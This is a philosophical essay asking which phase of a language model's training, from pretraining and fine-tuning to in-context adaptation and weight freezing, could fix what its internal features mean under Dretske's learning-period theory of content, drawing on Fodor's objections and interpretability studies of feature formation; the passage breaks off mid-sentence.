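# Where learning ends for a language model, and which phase of training could fix what its representations mean

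## How learning is supposed to fix meaning, and how language models learn

A theory of content tries to explain how something inside a person, an animal or a machine can be about something outside it. The *content* of a representation is what it is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. The thought that there is a dog in the yard, for example, is correct if there is one. Causal theories begin from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts its history of these theories with a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, followed by a much fuller version that Fred Dretske published in 1981. In Dretske's version, an internal state means whatever learning tied it to, and later departures from that tie are errors.

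Large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, are hard to fit into this account. Their developers train them in several stages, using different methods, and their behaviour keeps adjusting during use. If learning fixes what their internal states mean, defenders of the account have to specify which part of this process counts as learning.

### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

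Suppose an animal has an internal state D, such as the firing of a certain group of neurons, that is reliably triggered when the animal sees a dog. Seeing a fox sometimes triggers D too, if the fox is far away, partly hidden or in poor light. The obvious description is that the animal has mistaken the fox for a dog. On this description, D is about dogs, so its response to the fox is a *misrepresentation*, the use of a representation for something outside its content.

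The problem is with the claim that D is about dogs. If D is about dogs because dogs cause it, then it seems to be about foxes too, since they also cause it. We could therefore say that D is about dogs-or-foxes, in which case D is correct when the fox causes it at dusk, because a dog or a fox is present. Fodor (1984) gave the best-known statement of this difficulty in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. It is called the disjunction problem because logicians call "dog or fox" a disjunction.

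The same move is available for every supposed mistake. In *Covariance II*, Cummins considers a cat that sets off someone's dog-symbol, and finds that any reason a simple causal theorist has for calling this an error is a better reason for saying the symbol means dog-or-cat. Discounting the cat because the route from cats to the dog-symbol is unreliable doesn't help, since the route becomes perfectly reliable once the circumstances are described in enough detail (this cat, this distance, this light). Some confusions are systematic even without that detail, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse.

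Choosing dogs over foxes because they are more frequent doesn't help either. Suppose that of every 100 times D comes on, 97 involve a dog and three involve a fox. D goes with dogs-or-foxes all 100 times, so it correlates better with that disjunction than with either animal alone. Fodor thinks causal theories are committed to something like the view that a symbol represents whatever it correlates with best, and on that view D represents dogs-or-foxes.

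The causal theorist needs to sort the causes of D into those that help determine what it is about and those that merely trigger it. The sorting should not rely on what D means, since that is what the theory has to explain. Rønning (2008), in *Naturalizing Meaning*, describes the common strategy as dividing situations into two kinds. A state means whatever causes it in situations of a privileged kind, and it keeps that meaning in all other situations, where it can be false.

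Philosophers disagree over which situations fix what a representation means. Some choose normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. Others appeal to evolution, so that a representation D would be about dogs if it spread because it helped the animal's ancestors deal with dogs. Many doubt that natural selection works on anything as fine-grained as a single representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evolution would also have to supply innate ideas of skyscrapers and movie stars. Dretske chose the period in which the animal learns.

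### Dretske's account

Dretske starts with information and works up to meaning. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, his own summary of the 1981 book, defines information by a conditional probability. A signal r carries the information that some object s is F (that this animal is a dog, for instance) when two conditions hold:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1

P(s is F | k) < 1

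The letter k stands for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The first condition requires that the signal leave no chance that s is not F. The second rules out cases where k alone makes it certain that s is F, because the signal would then add nothing. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the gauge's reading, is 1.

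A chess example shows what k does. Suppose someone tells a player that her opponent's knight did not move to a certain square. If she already knows that his pieces occupy all but one of the other squares it could have reached, the message carries the information that the knight is on the remaining one. The message carries much less information to somebody without that knowledge.

The probabilities must also be based on laws. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature next door, even if the two rooms happen to be the same temperature, because it would give the same reading whatever the temperature there.

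Dretske gives three reasons for setting the threshold at exactly 1, even though that looks excessive. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown, and so carry both pieces of information, without carrying the information that it is a brown dog. The probability of both together can fall below 0.9 (it is about 0.83 if they are independent). Second, information would be lost in transmission. Under what Dretske calls the xerox principle, if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. But if each link has a probability of 0.91, the probability for the whole chain can fall below the threshold even though every link meets it. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary and would break the connection between information and knowledge. Someone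 who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

These reasons also count against letting the majority of cases determine what D means. If three in every hundred cases are foxes, P(dog | D) is 0.97, which is below the required 1, while P(dog or fox | D) is 1.

Dretske holds that information flows only against a background of conditions that we treat as stable, and that possible changes in those conditions do not enter the calculation. Otherwise, perhaps no gauge would carry any information, because springs weaken and wires corrode, and so the probability would never reach 1. He admits that there is something arbitrary or pragmatic in what we allow into the background. This concession matters because the same state can meet the condition against one background and fail it against another.

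Information in this sense cannot be false, because if r makes it certain that s is F, then s is F. But beliefs have content and can be false, so a theory of content has to add something to information.

Dretske uses a map to explain the addition. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, and it still means this when the map-maker has made a mistake, because map-makers gave blue ink the job of carrying that information. The job belongs to the *type*, blue ink as a kind of mark. A particular patch, a *token* of the type, inherits the meaning even when it fails at the job. Nobody assigns jobs to neurons, but on Dretske's view they acquire them through learning.

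A child can learn what a bird is from a teacher who shows her birds and other things and gives her feedback on her answers. In time, some structure in her head comes to respond to the information that a thing is a bird, despite differences in colour, posture and size. Dretske regards how this happens as a miracle. In a passage of his 1981 book that Fodor quotes, he has the learner receive signals strong enough to deliver the required information, which for birds presumably means seeing one clearly rather than as a speck on the horizon. Once the structure has developed, other signals can activate it, as when the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The event in her head is a token of a type that learning developed for birds, so it falsely represents the aeroplane as a bird.

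Learning also has to single out one piece of information from the many that arrive together. Every sample of water a child meets contains oxygen, so every signal that carries the information "this is water" also carries the information "this contains oxygen". Dretske argues that whether she acquires the concept of water or of oxygen depends on which properties of the signal cause her response. One can test which concept she has by offering her rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. When one piece of information nests inside another, as "this is an animal" nests inside "this is a dog", the content is the most specific piece.

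While the animal learns, in good conditions, D comes to occur only when there is a dog, so P(dog | D) = 1 in those conditions. That gives D its content. Later, a fox sets off D at dusk. The probability of a dog given D over the animal's whole life is now below 1, but on this account only the learning period fixes D's content, so D still means dog and misrepresents the fox.

The account therefore needs learning to stop. If it never did, the fox at dusk would be part of the learning period, just as the dogs were. D would then have a history of dogs and foxes, and so the content dog-or-fox, which a fox satisfies. Anything else that set D off would widen the content in the same way, so D could never misrepresent anything. Dretske allows that a child's concept of water may sharpen over time into something closer to the adult one, which already makes it less clear when learning stops, and Fodor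 denied that there was any principled way to separate the learning period from what follows.

The account also covers only representations that a system acquires by learning. Fodor and Cummins both object to this limitation because much of what is in the human mind may be innate. It matters less for a language model, because the model's stored numbers usually start out random and nearly everything in them that anyone would want to interpret comes from training.

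### Weights and activations

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and, through a long series of fairly simple calculations, gives a probability to every possible next token. ("Token" here means a word or piece of a word, unlike in the philosophers' distinction between tokens and types.) The *weights* are the network's stored numbers, billions of them in a large model, which change during training but not during ordinary use. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes afresh for each input, layer by layer, to produce its output.

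Researchers who look for something like D in a language model usually look among the activations. They hope to find a *feature*, a direction or pattern that responds to something identifiable, such as text about dogs, and that affects later processing. The weights cause the feature to occur on particular occasions, when the input contains something about dogs.

Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should distinguish the contents stored in a network's weights from the contents of the activations that pass through it, and more generally that we should stop looking for a single bearer of content in these systems. On Mallory's account, transformers, the design behind most current language models, contain several. Some content lies in directions, and some lies in the distances between activations. The network can use these distances because components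 called attention heads compare the activations at different places in the text. Other representations are just labels. In some ways of dividing text into tokens, for instance, no relation among the labels mirrors any relation among the things they stand for.

A model might be wrong in its weights or in its activations. Suppose a model's weights dispose it to complete "A fox is a kind of" with "rodent". If weights have content at all, some of that content is false, even when the model isn't running. Now suppose instead that the model completes the sentence correctly, but a vague description of a fox (a reddish animal trotting out of a hedge with its ears up) activates its dog feature. This second error occurs in the activations on a particular occasion, and it is the one that resembles the animal's mistake at dusk. So anyone who holds that a phase of training fixes content should say whether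 they mean the content of the weights or of the activations.

### From random numbers to a model in use

*Pretraining* comes first and uses by far the most text. The network gets a passage from a very large collection of documents and gives a probability to each possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token that really follows. The usual measure of error, the loss, is

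loss = −log P(actual next token | preceding tokens)

If the passage reads "the shepherd whistled and the dog came", and the model gave "dog" a probability of 0.25 where it appears, the loss on that word is 1.39 in natural logarithms. With a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. The program then works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes the change. Training a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The text itself provides the signal for these changes, and no teacher shows the model dogs and non-dogs or corrects its use of the word.

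The new weights last until further training changes them. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called *checkpoints*, so researchers can often examine an earlier state of the model, whereas the child's teacher cannot go back and examine an earlier state of the child.

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training from a pretrained checkpoint, usually updating the weights by the same method, but on example prompts paired with responses that the developers have chosen. People or other models write these responses, and the loss typically counts only the response tokens. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in documents. After supervised fine-tuning, it tends to answer. The effect lasts, as it does with pretraining. However, some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small added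 set, which developers can remove.

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the model generates responses and a separate scorer rates them. The scorer may be a second network trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, or a program that checks a sum or runs tests on code. For example, a model might be given the same description of an animal eight times and have to name the animal each time. If five attempts are right and score 1, and three are wrong and score 0, the average is 0.625. One common method, roughly, makes each attempt more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.375 and the wrong ones a weight of −0.625. Many recipes also add a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting point.

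This phase also changes the weights, and the change persists until later training undoes it. But the training signal is now an evaluation of a whole response, and it does not specify what a better response would have been. On a stabilisation account, evaluations like these are a natural place to look for a system's standard of success, because that standard comes from the outcomes that caused the system's dispositions to persist. Developers do not always run the phases in this order. They may run several rounds of fine-tuning, or return to next-token prediction on special material in between.

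The weights normally stop changing once people begin to use the model, but the model can still adapt to the text in its prompt. A user might give six example lines in which "dog" labels every fox and "fox" labels every dog, and then ask for a seventh. A capable model will often use the swapped labels. This is *in-context adaptation*. The earlier lines affect only the activations, through attention heads that draw on those lines when the network processes the later ones. The process involves no loss or score. The effect lasts as long as the examples remain in the model's input, and a new conversation starts from the same weights with no trace of the swap. Some software prolongs the effect by saving notes from one conversation and pasting them into the prompt of the next.

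In *continual updating*, a system keeps changing its weights, or some other store of learned numbers, while people use it, so there is no set point at which learning ends. The updates can use any of the earlier training signals: the next token of incoming text, a user's correction treated as an example response, or a score for how a task turned out. Each change lasts until a later update overwrites it or the operator restores an old checkpoint. Operators of commercial chatbots have usually kept the weights fixed and replaced the whole model from time to time. But if a model does update during use, a description of a fox that activates the dog feature may also be part of the training that determines what activates that feature later.

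## The objection that learning has no principled end

Fodor raised two objections to the learning period in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* and returned to them in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, where he also proposed a theory of content that needs no such period. The *boundary objection* is that no principled line separates the learning period from what follows. The *counterfactual objection* is that even a sharp line would not help Dretske, because a fox shown to the animal during training would have set off the same state. Most replies address only one of these objections.

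### What Fodor objected to

A child learning the word "dog" uses it correctly, calls a fox a dog, corrects herself, and then wonders whether wolves count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the episodes in which she is working out what the word means and those in which she is simply using it as thoroughly intermingled. Whether she eventually settles on a usage or never stops learning, there is no obvious day when her mistakes stop shaping the word's meaning and start counting only as mistakes.

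Cummins thinks we can't say that learning ends when the learner's internal state D becomes a perfect indicator of dogs, because creatures seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. If only learning that ends in perfection is genuine, there may be no genuine learning. We also can't say that learning ends when D comes to mean dog, since the learning period was supposed to explain why D means dog.

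Perfect indication doesn't guarantee learning, either. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, describes Robert Rescorla's experiment on two groups of rats. In both groups a shock accompanied every tone, so the probability of a shock given the tone was 1. One group also got shocks without the tone. Rats that have learned to connect the tone with shock press a bar less when they hear it, but the rats that got the extra shocks didn't. So we can't identify the learning period by finding when the probability is 1.

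The counterfactual objection applies even if learning ends at a definite moment, as Dretske requires. Suppose a pupil trains on dogs until noon on Friday, when her training ends, and at one minute past noon a fox sets off D. Dretske wants to call this a mistake. But if the same fox had appeared at one minute to noon, it would have set off D then too, since nothing in her head changed at noon. We could equally say that she had learned to respond to dogs-or-foxes, which would make her response to the fox after noon correct. Fodor later argued more generally that there will always be "indefinitely many properties whose instantiations are not encountered in any finite linguistic apprenticeship", so indefinitely many disjunctions fit everything the pupil did in training.

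Dretske can't reply that no fox happened to come by, because his definition of information excludes coincidences. If a fox would have set off D during training, then D never carried the information that a dog was present. If a fox would not have set it off, it is hard to see why one sets it off afterwards.

A natural way out of this dilemma is to suppose that the pupil trained in good light, where a fox would not have set off D, and then met her fox at dusk. That is consistent, but it makes the error depend on the light rather than the date, since applying D to a fox at dusk would be just as much a mistake on Thursday as on Saturday. This replaces the learning period with a theory of good conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the difficulties with those. Such a theory must explain why D means dog and not dog-in-good-light. It must also explain why D keeps its good-light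 meaning at dusk, when we could say that it means dog in one condition and dog-or-fox in the other.

The teacher meant the pupil to learn about dogs and would have corrected her about the fox, but the teacher's intention is itself a mental state with content. A theory that uses this intention to explain what the pupil means must still explain how the intention gets its content.

### A vague line can still mark a real difference

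One reply to the boundary objection is that plenty of real differences have vague borders. Day becomes night at no exact minute, but noon and midnight are still different. Likewise, a child is clearly learning the word "dog" in her first week of using it, and at forty she mostly isn't. In between, there would sometimes be no definite answer to whether calling a fox a "dog" was an error. That seems tolerable, because some uses of words seem neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

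This reply is correct about vagueness, and Fodor's objection would be weak if it were only that nobody can name the day on which learning stops. But learning and use overlap, whereas day and night occupy separate hours with a blurry patch between them. A child keeps learning a word while using it, much as people keep building a town while living in it.

Even if we could sort a child's life roughly into learning and later use, we would still need a reason to think that a fox in the earlier part helps to fix what D is about and a fox in the later part doesn't. The reply doesn't provide one. It also leaves the counterfactual objection unanswered, because a pupil whose learning has no exact end would still have responded to a fox if one had appeared well before learning ended.

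### Why a state came to control behaviour

Dretske later revised his account and explained more of what learning does. In a 1986 paper that Cummins discusses, he held that a state means what it has the function of indicating. His example is a kind of bacterium with tiny internal magnets, which steer it away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A more complicated creature might avoid such water using several sensors, and might learn to use new cues in place of old ones. No fixed list of cues would trigger its avoidance, but throughout its life the cues would be signs of oxygen-free water, so Dretske takes the state to indicate that water.

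Continued learning helps this argument, because the changing cues are the reason for thinking that none of them is the content. But the argument only helps us choose between a distant cause, such as the water, and the nearer causes that lead from it to the state. Cummins points out that it does not solve the disjunction problem, and Slater concludes that Dretske has at best shown that error is logically possible, without showing how a physical system could make an error given the laws of nature.

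The account in Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, is more promising. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate it with a rat in a cage that has a light and a lever. An internal state of the rat, C, indicates that the light is on, but at first C has no effect on the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing it with the light off produces nothing. Gradually, C comes to cause pressing. C would not have come to do so if the food had not depended on the light, so C now causes pressing partly because it indicates the light. For Dretske, this history gives C the function of indicating the light, and that function gives C its content.

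The account depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Suppose someone's thermostat is wired to his garage door, and the door opens on a hot afternoon. The heat is the *triggering cause*, which explains why the door opened then. The *structuring cause* explains why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house. Similarly, a fox can be the triggering cause of D on some evening without having played any part in how D came to control behaviour.

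Rupert's *Representation and Mental Representation* applies the account to a case much like the dog and the fox. Cows set off a certain state in a farmhand, and horses sometimes do too, so in Dretske's strict sense the state carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse. When the state is active, the farmhand fetches a milking stool. If fetching the stool has led to success in the presence of cows, and horses have played no such part in the farmhand's learning, the state has acquired the function of indicating cows. It then represents cows even though horses still set it off.

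This answers much of the counterfactual objection. If a horse had appeared during the learning period, it would have caused the state, as Fodor says. But the farmhand would have carried his stool to the horse and got no milk, so the horse would not have strengthened the link between the state and carrying the stool. Dretske therefore needs to claim only that the state's effects on behaviour were rewarded because of cows, not that only cows would have caused the state.

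The answer is weaker where the same behaviour works for both animals. If a rabbit freezes whenever a dog or a fox approaches, and this saves it from both, then on this account the content of its state is something like dog-or-fox, or perhaps predator. That may well be right for the rabbit, but it would be a worse result for a person who runs away from both dogs and foxes but thinks of them as different animals.

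The phrase "because of what it indicates" is also somewhat imprecise. If indicating cows requires a probability of 1, the farmhand's state never indicated cows, so it can't have gained control because it indicated them. Rupert's version avoids this problem because it depends on which animal was present on each successful occasion. Lockery and Stich describe indication as strong correlation, which also avoids the problem, but then Dretske would have to answer his own arguments against any threshold below 1.

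In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, Dretske holds that C gains its meaning at the moment when what it indicates begins to help explain behaviour. The boundary objection is that there is no such moment in the rat, because C gains control gradually. The vagueness reply works better here than it did before, because we now know that between the early and later trials C comes to control the rat's lever pressing, and does so for a reason.

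But rewards may continue after that. Suppose that after a year the experimenter begins to give food for pressing when a buzzer sounds, and the buzzer also sets off C. It is unclear whether C has acquired a new function or the rat is being rewarded for mistakes. On Rupert's description, a state can qualify by keeping control over behaviour as well as by gaining it. If rewards that only maintain control also count, the learning period lasts as long as the rewards do. So the boundary objection returns in a narrower form, because we know what kind of event fixes content but not which events of that kind count.

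### The first cause

Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, puts the boundary at the beginning of learning instead of the end. Artiga (2012), in *Prinz's Theory of Conceptual Content*, sets out Prinz's two conditions for a concept to be about Xs. First, Xs must reliably cause the concept, both in actual situations and in similar possible ones where the person has the concept. Second, an X must have been the concept's *incipient cause*, the thing that originally produced it. Dretske's learning period inspired this second condition. For example, if dogs and foxes both reliably cause a concept D, but a dog originally produced it, then D is about dogs.

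If only the beginning of learning matters, nobody needs to know when it ends, so the boundary objection no longer applies in its original form. Prinz can also answer the counterfactual objection. A fox would have set off D if one had been present during training, but no fox started the learning of D. If one had, D would have been about foxes, and Prinz can accept that.

Prinz's account makes a concept's meaning depend heavily on its first cause, and Artiga sees no reason why that one event should matter so much. Artiga's example is someone who forms a concept on seeing a caiman and then applies it to crocodiles for the rest of his life. Prinz's conditions seem to imply that he has been wrong about every crocodile. Prinz suggests that the concept he applies to crocodiles is a new one, but it is hard to say when it began. If the first crocodile started it, then any unfamiliar animal starts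 a new concept and nobody ever misapplies an old one. If it began with, say, the five-hundredth crocodile, the man was wrong about the 499th and right about the next. Artiga thinks it more plausible that the meaning shifted gradually, which a theory of first causes cannot allow.

In a neural network, the first cause looks even less important. The weights start out random, so the direction in the activations that will later respond to dogs has some value on the first text the network processes, which might be about tax law. We could ignore everything before the direction becomes a recognisable dog feature, but that change may also be gradual.

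### Where a model's learning might end

A child's learning has no visible end, but a language model's training has several, and developers record them. Pretraining and each round of fine-tuning stop at a known step, usually with a saved checkpoint, and even a prompt has a last token. Anyone with the logs can find these points without knowing what any feature means, so Cummins's worry about circularity doesn't arise.

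A model's training has many boundaries, some set by a change in the training signal and others by when the budget ran out. The boundary objection should therefore be restated as the difficulty of saying why any of them should matter to meaning.

The counterfactual objection is easy to test on a language model, whereas with the pupil we could only imagine what a fox at one minute to noon would have done. We can find a vague description of a fox that activates the dog feature in the finished model, then give the same description to a checkpoint from just before the end of training. The feature will almost certainly respond there too, because one step of training usually changes the weights very little.

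An invented case shows how much depends on where we say learning ends. Suppose a feature D fires 950,000 times on dogs and 50,000 times on foxes during pretraining. The model is then fine-tuned on clear descriptions of animals. D fires another 10,000 times, always on dogs, and the developers reward the model for calling these animals dogs. Later, a user writes that "dog" will include foxes in this conversation and gives a few examples of both animals, all of which make D fire. D then fires again on a vague description of a fox.

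The table shows how this last firing is judged under Dretske's original rule, which takes D's content to be the narrowest description that fits every case in which D fired during the learning period. The middle column treats everything up to the boundary as the learning period, and the last column includes only the most recent phase.

| Learning ends | Everything up to that point counts | Only the most recent phase counts |
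|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | Correct: D means dog-or-fox | Correct: D means dog-or-fox |
| After fine-tuning | Correct: the pretraining foxes are still in the record | Misrepresentation: D means dog |
| After the prompt | Correct: D means dog-or-fox | Correct: the prompt's examples include foxes |
| Never | Correct, as any firing would be | Correct, as any firing would be |

The last firing is an error in only one case out of eight. If the whole record counts, it makes no difference where learning ends, because the foxes were there from the start. Fine-tuning only reduces the share of foxes from 5% to about 4.95%. If the majority of cases fixed what D means, the fox would be an error even after pretraining, but D would still correlate better with dogs-or-foxes than with dogs.

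The one verdict of misrepresentation is fragile too, because it depends on the developers having used only clear descriptions in fine-tuning. A vaguely described fox would have activated D there as well, so the counterfactual objection applies. Dretske's 1988 account preserves the verdict, because calling that fox a dog would have earned no reward. On Prinz's account, D's content depends on which animal first produced it. If that means the animal that caused D's first firing, and the pretraining documents came in random order, D had a one in twenty chance of being about foxes.

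Under the user's rule, the word "dog" is the right answer to the vague description, whatever the feature D means. Whether the prompt also changes what D means is a separate question, which depends partly on how prompts affect a model's activations.

### Phases that run into one another

The recorded lines between phases are also less tidy in practice than this invented case suggests. Many developers now add a stage, often called *mid-training*, between the bulk of pretraining and fine-tuning. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did this with its OLMo 2 models, documented around the beginning of 2025. After a long run of next-token prediction, mostly on web text, it continued training on a smaller, selected mixture that included instructions paired with answers, which are typical of supervised fine-tuning. So a question about dogs and its answer might fall on either side of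 the line between pretraining and fine-tuning, depending on which file the developers put them in.

If the same text can change the weights in much the same way in both phases, it would be odd for it to help fix a feature's content in only one of them. Someone who thinks pretraining fixes content would do better to appeal to its training signal, next-token prediction, than to the name of the phase.

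Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning also alternate. Alibaba fine-tuned its largest Qwen3 models of 2025 with supervised training, then reinforcement learning, then supervised training again, then more reinforcement learning. If only the most recent phase determines a feature's content, that content could change at each step and change back at the next, even if the feature kept responding to nearly the same inputs.

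DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, in two passes from the same pretrained model. In the first, it fine-tuned the model on a small set of worked solutions, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write many more solutions. In the second, it went back to the pretrained weights, fine-tuned them on selected solutions along with other material, and applied reinforcement learning again. The first round of rewards therefore influenced R1 only through text that another model had written.

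On Dretske's 1988 account, whether that first round helped to give R1's features their content depends on why those features came to control the model's output. The early rewards are part of the explanation, but only indirectly, like the experience of a teacher who learned by trial and error and then wrote a textbook. Dretske's rat learned from its own rewards, so it isn't obvious from his account whether the teacher's successes count as part of the pupil's learning period.

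### Freezing the weights at release

Release is a clearer boundary than any of these. During training, a fox that sets off D can lead to a change in the weights, and so in what sets off D later. After release it can't, if the weights stay fixed, as they usually do. We can describe this causal difference without mentioning what anything means, and there is no boundary as sharp in a child's life.

But the difference determines only when the record ends, not which events in it matter, and in the invented case the record at release contains 50,000 foxes. It also doesn't answer the counterfactual objection, because D responds to exactly the same things just after the weights are frozen as it did just before.

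The view that learning ends when the weights freeze also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a developer makes two identical copies of a model, freezes one for release and keeps the other for further training. Both then receive the same vague description of a fox, and D fires in both through the same calculation. The fox falls within the learning period of only the unfrozen copy, so the same firing could be an error in the released copy but help to fix the content of D in the other.

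Theories that base content on history already accept that physical duplicates can differ in content. In the standard example, which Artiga discusses, lightning strikes a swamp and produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Many of these theories imply that Swampman has no thoughts about anything, because he has no past. The two models, however, have the same past up to the moment of copying, and differ only in whether someone has switched off further updates.

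Someone who holds that learning ends at release could reply that this switch is a real physical difference, and it is. But then a technician could turn D's response to a description of a fox from part of its learning into a mistake by freezing the weights a second before the description arrived, even though the model would process the description in the same way. That is hard to believe unless something about the training before the switch had already given D a content that excludes foxes.

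## The view that pretraining fixes content

If freezing the weights can't by itself turn D's response to a fox into a mistake, something earlier must have given D a content that excludes foxes. Pretraining is the obvious candidate. A network starts pretraining with random weights and nothing anyone would call a dog feature, and finishes able to complete sentences about kennels and distemper. Fine-tuning can then teach the model to answer questions about dogs helpfully from a few thousand examples, but only because it doesn't have to learn about dogs from them. So pretraining looks like the closest thing in a model's history to Dretske's learning period, and what follows looks more like using what was learned.

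### Why features form during pretraining

Pretraining has also usually been by far the largest phase of training, which gives some reason to think it fixes content. OpenAI reported in 2022 that fine-tuning its largest InstructGPT model, a forerunner of ChatGPT, took less than 2% of the computation used for pretraining. This argument is weaker now, since xAI announced in July 2025 that it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. Size is also not a very good guide to which phase fixes meaning, because a single lesson can settle what a word means even if years of practice follow without changing it.

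A better argument starts from why features form. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that a model learns to distinguish two kinds of input only if doing so improves its predictions. Their example is a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Telling this bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps the model predict the words that come next.

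We can apply this to D, which in the invented case fired on 950,000 dogs and 50,000 foxes during pretraining. Suppose D makes the word "leash" more likely. In a passage about a dog where "leash" comes next, D raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4, so the loss on that word falls by 1.39. In a passage about a fox where "den" comes next, D lowers its probability from 0.2 to 0.05, so the loss rises by 1.39. If every firing had one of these two effects, D would lower the loss by about 1.25 per firing on average. Training would keep D because it lowers the loss on dog passages, even though it raises the loss on fox passages.

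This is Dretske's 1988 account with better predictions in place of food or milk, and it answers the counterfactual objection in the same way. A defender of the pretraining view needs this version, because under Dretske's original rule the foxes would give D the content dog-or-fox.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, offer a more general argument about function. They compare training with natural selection, which supplies the functions in evolutionary theories of content. Natural selection tends to keep traits that help animals survive and reproduce, and training tends to keep arrangements of weights that help the model predict text. They conclude that a weight configuration's role in minimising the loss determines its function. Mutations are random, whereas the training program moves the weights towards lower loss. They consider this an important difference but don't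 think it affects their conclusion, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

The argument is incomplete. Every useful weight has the function of lowering the loss, so that function doesn't determine whether D is about dogs or foxes. For that we need to know how D lowered the loss, as in the example of the leash and the den. Goldstein and Levinstein also assign the function to weights but the truth conditions to activations. The gap between the two is small if training selected the weights because they made D fire on text about dogs, but this still needs to be shown.

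Fine-tuning also adjusts weights to reduce a loss or raise a score, so the argument favours pretraining only if features already have their functions when pretraining ends. Researchers can partly check whether they do by examining checkpoints.

### When features appear

In an early experiment of this kind, from 2023, Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on half a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid (*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, 2024). Before each program, the text gave five starting grids and the grids that the program turned them into, but it never showed the robot's position partway through. Jin and Rinard then used probes, small classifiers trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, to look for the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it.

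For the first half of training, the model mostly produced repetitive programs. At one point, it responded to every request with the same nine instructions to pick up a marker. In the third quarter, its programs became varied, but only about 25% of them worked by the end of it. In the last quarter, the proportion that worked rose to 92.4%, and the probes' accuracy rose with it. By the end, the best probe recovered the robot's situation with about 82% accuracy. Probes that Jin and Rinard trained to read the instructions under different rules did worse, which suggests that the original probes weren't simply computing the robot's position from a record of the program.

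Next-token prediction can produce features that track something the text never describes. In this case they appeared late in training, though in larger models trained on ordinary text, some grammatical features appear very early.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied checkpoints of three models with about a billion parameters each. One model, Pythia, improved from chance to over 90% accuracy at matching verbs to their subjects between 128 million and 4 billion tokens into its 286-billion-token training run. To find the features responsible, the researchers trained a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of several checkpoints using one shared list of features. They then estimated how much removing each feature would harm the choice of verb at each checkpoint.

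The effect of some features rose and fell during training. Across three checkpoints, a feature for the singular noun "woman" had 55% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10% at 4 billion and 34% at 286 billion. A feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" or "bloggers", had most of its effect at 4 billion, and one for prepositions had nearly all of its effect at 286 billion. Many of the early features responded to fragments of words, such as the "-ans" in "vans", while later ones were often more abstract.

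This doesn't establish that features keep their content while becoming more or less useful. A crosscoder is good at showing when a feature matters, but it can't easily show a feature changing what it responds to, because it computes a single strength for each feature from all the checkpoints together. If a direction responded to dogs at one checkpoint and to dogs and foxes at the next, the crosscoder would probably list two features, one fading and one emerging.

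Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, come closer to Goldstein and Levinstein's question, because they measure when the loss is sensitive to a particular concept. They took 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and 12 concepts, ranging from a word's frequency to its part of speech. For each concept, a probe identifies the directions in the activations from which one can read it off. They then calculate

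engagement = log₂(share of the loss's sensitivity in those directions ÷ share expected in random directions)

If the directions for "part of speech" make up 1% of the dimensions but account for 4% of the sensitivity, the engagement is 2. A probe can succeed by memorising individual words, so Wang and colleagues subtract the engagement for a control task in which words have random labels. They call the result Concept Energy.

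For concepts that sort words into categories, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. Its first clear peak came before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger one. After its peak, the energy for parts of speech fell but stayed above zero. The energy for word frequency peaked early in one layer of the larger model, then climbed again and ended high.

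Whether these later levels matter depends on whether content comes only from the events that give a state its control over behaviour or also from those that maintain it, which the example of Dretske's rat left open. If only the events that establish control count, the features for parts of speech may have got their content in the first 1% of pretraining, and the other 99% is later use. If maintenance counts too, the learning period for word frequency lasts at least until the final checkpoint. Sensitivity is only indirect evidence of either kind of event, since it measures how much a change in the activations would affect the loss, not which passages changed the weights.

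### Does pretraining have an end of its own?

Pretraining could still provide a principled boundary if the representations themselves settled down at some point. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked for such points in OLMo and Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. They fed each checkpoint a large sample of texts, took the activations at the last token of each, and measured how widely these spread out. One measure, RankMe, is

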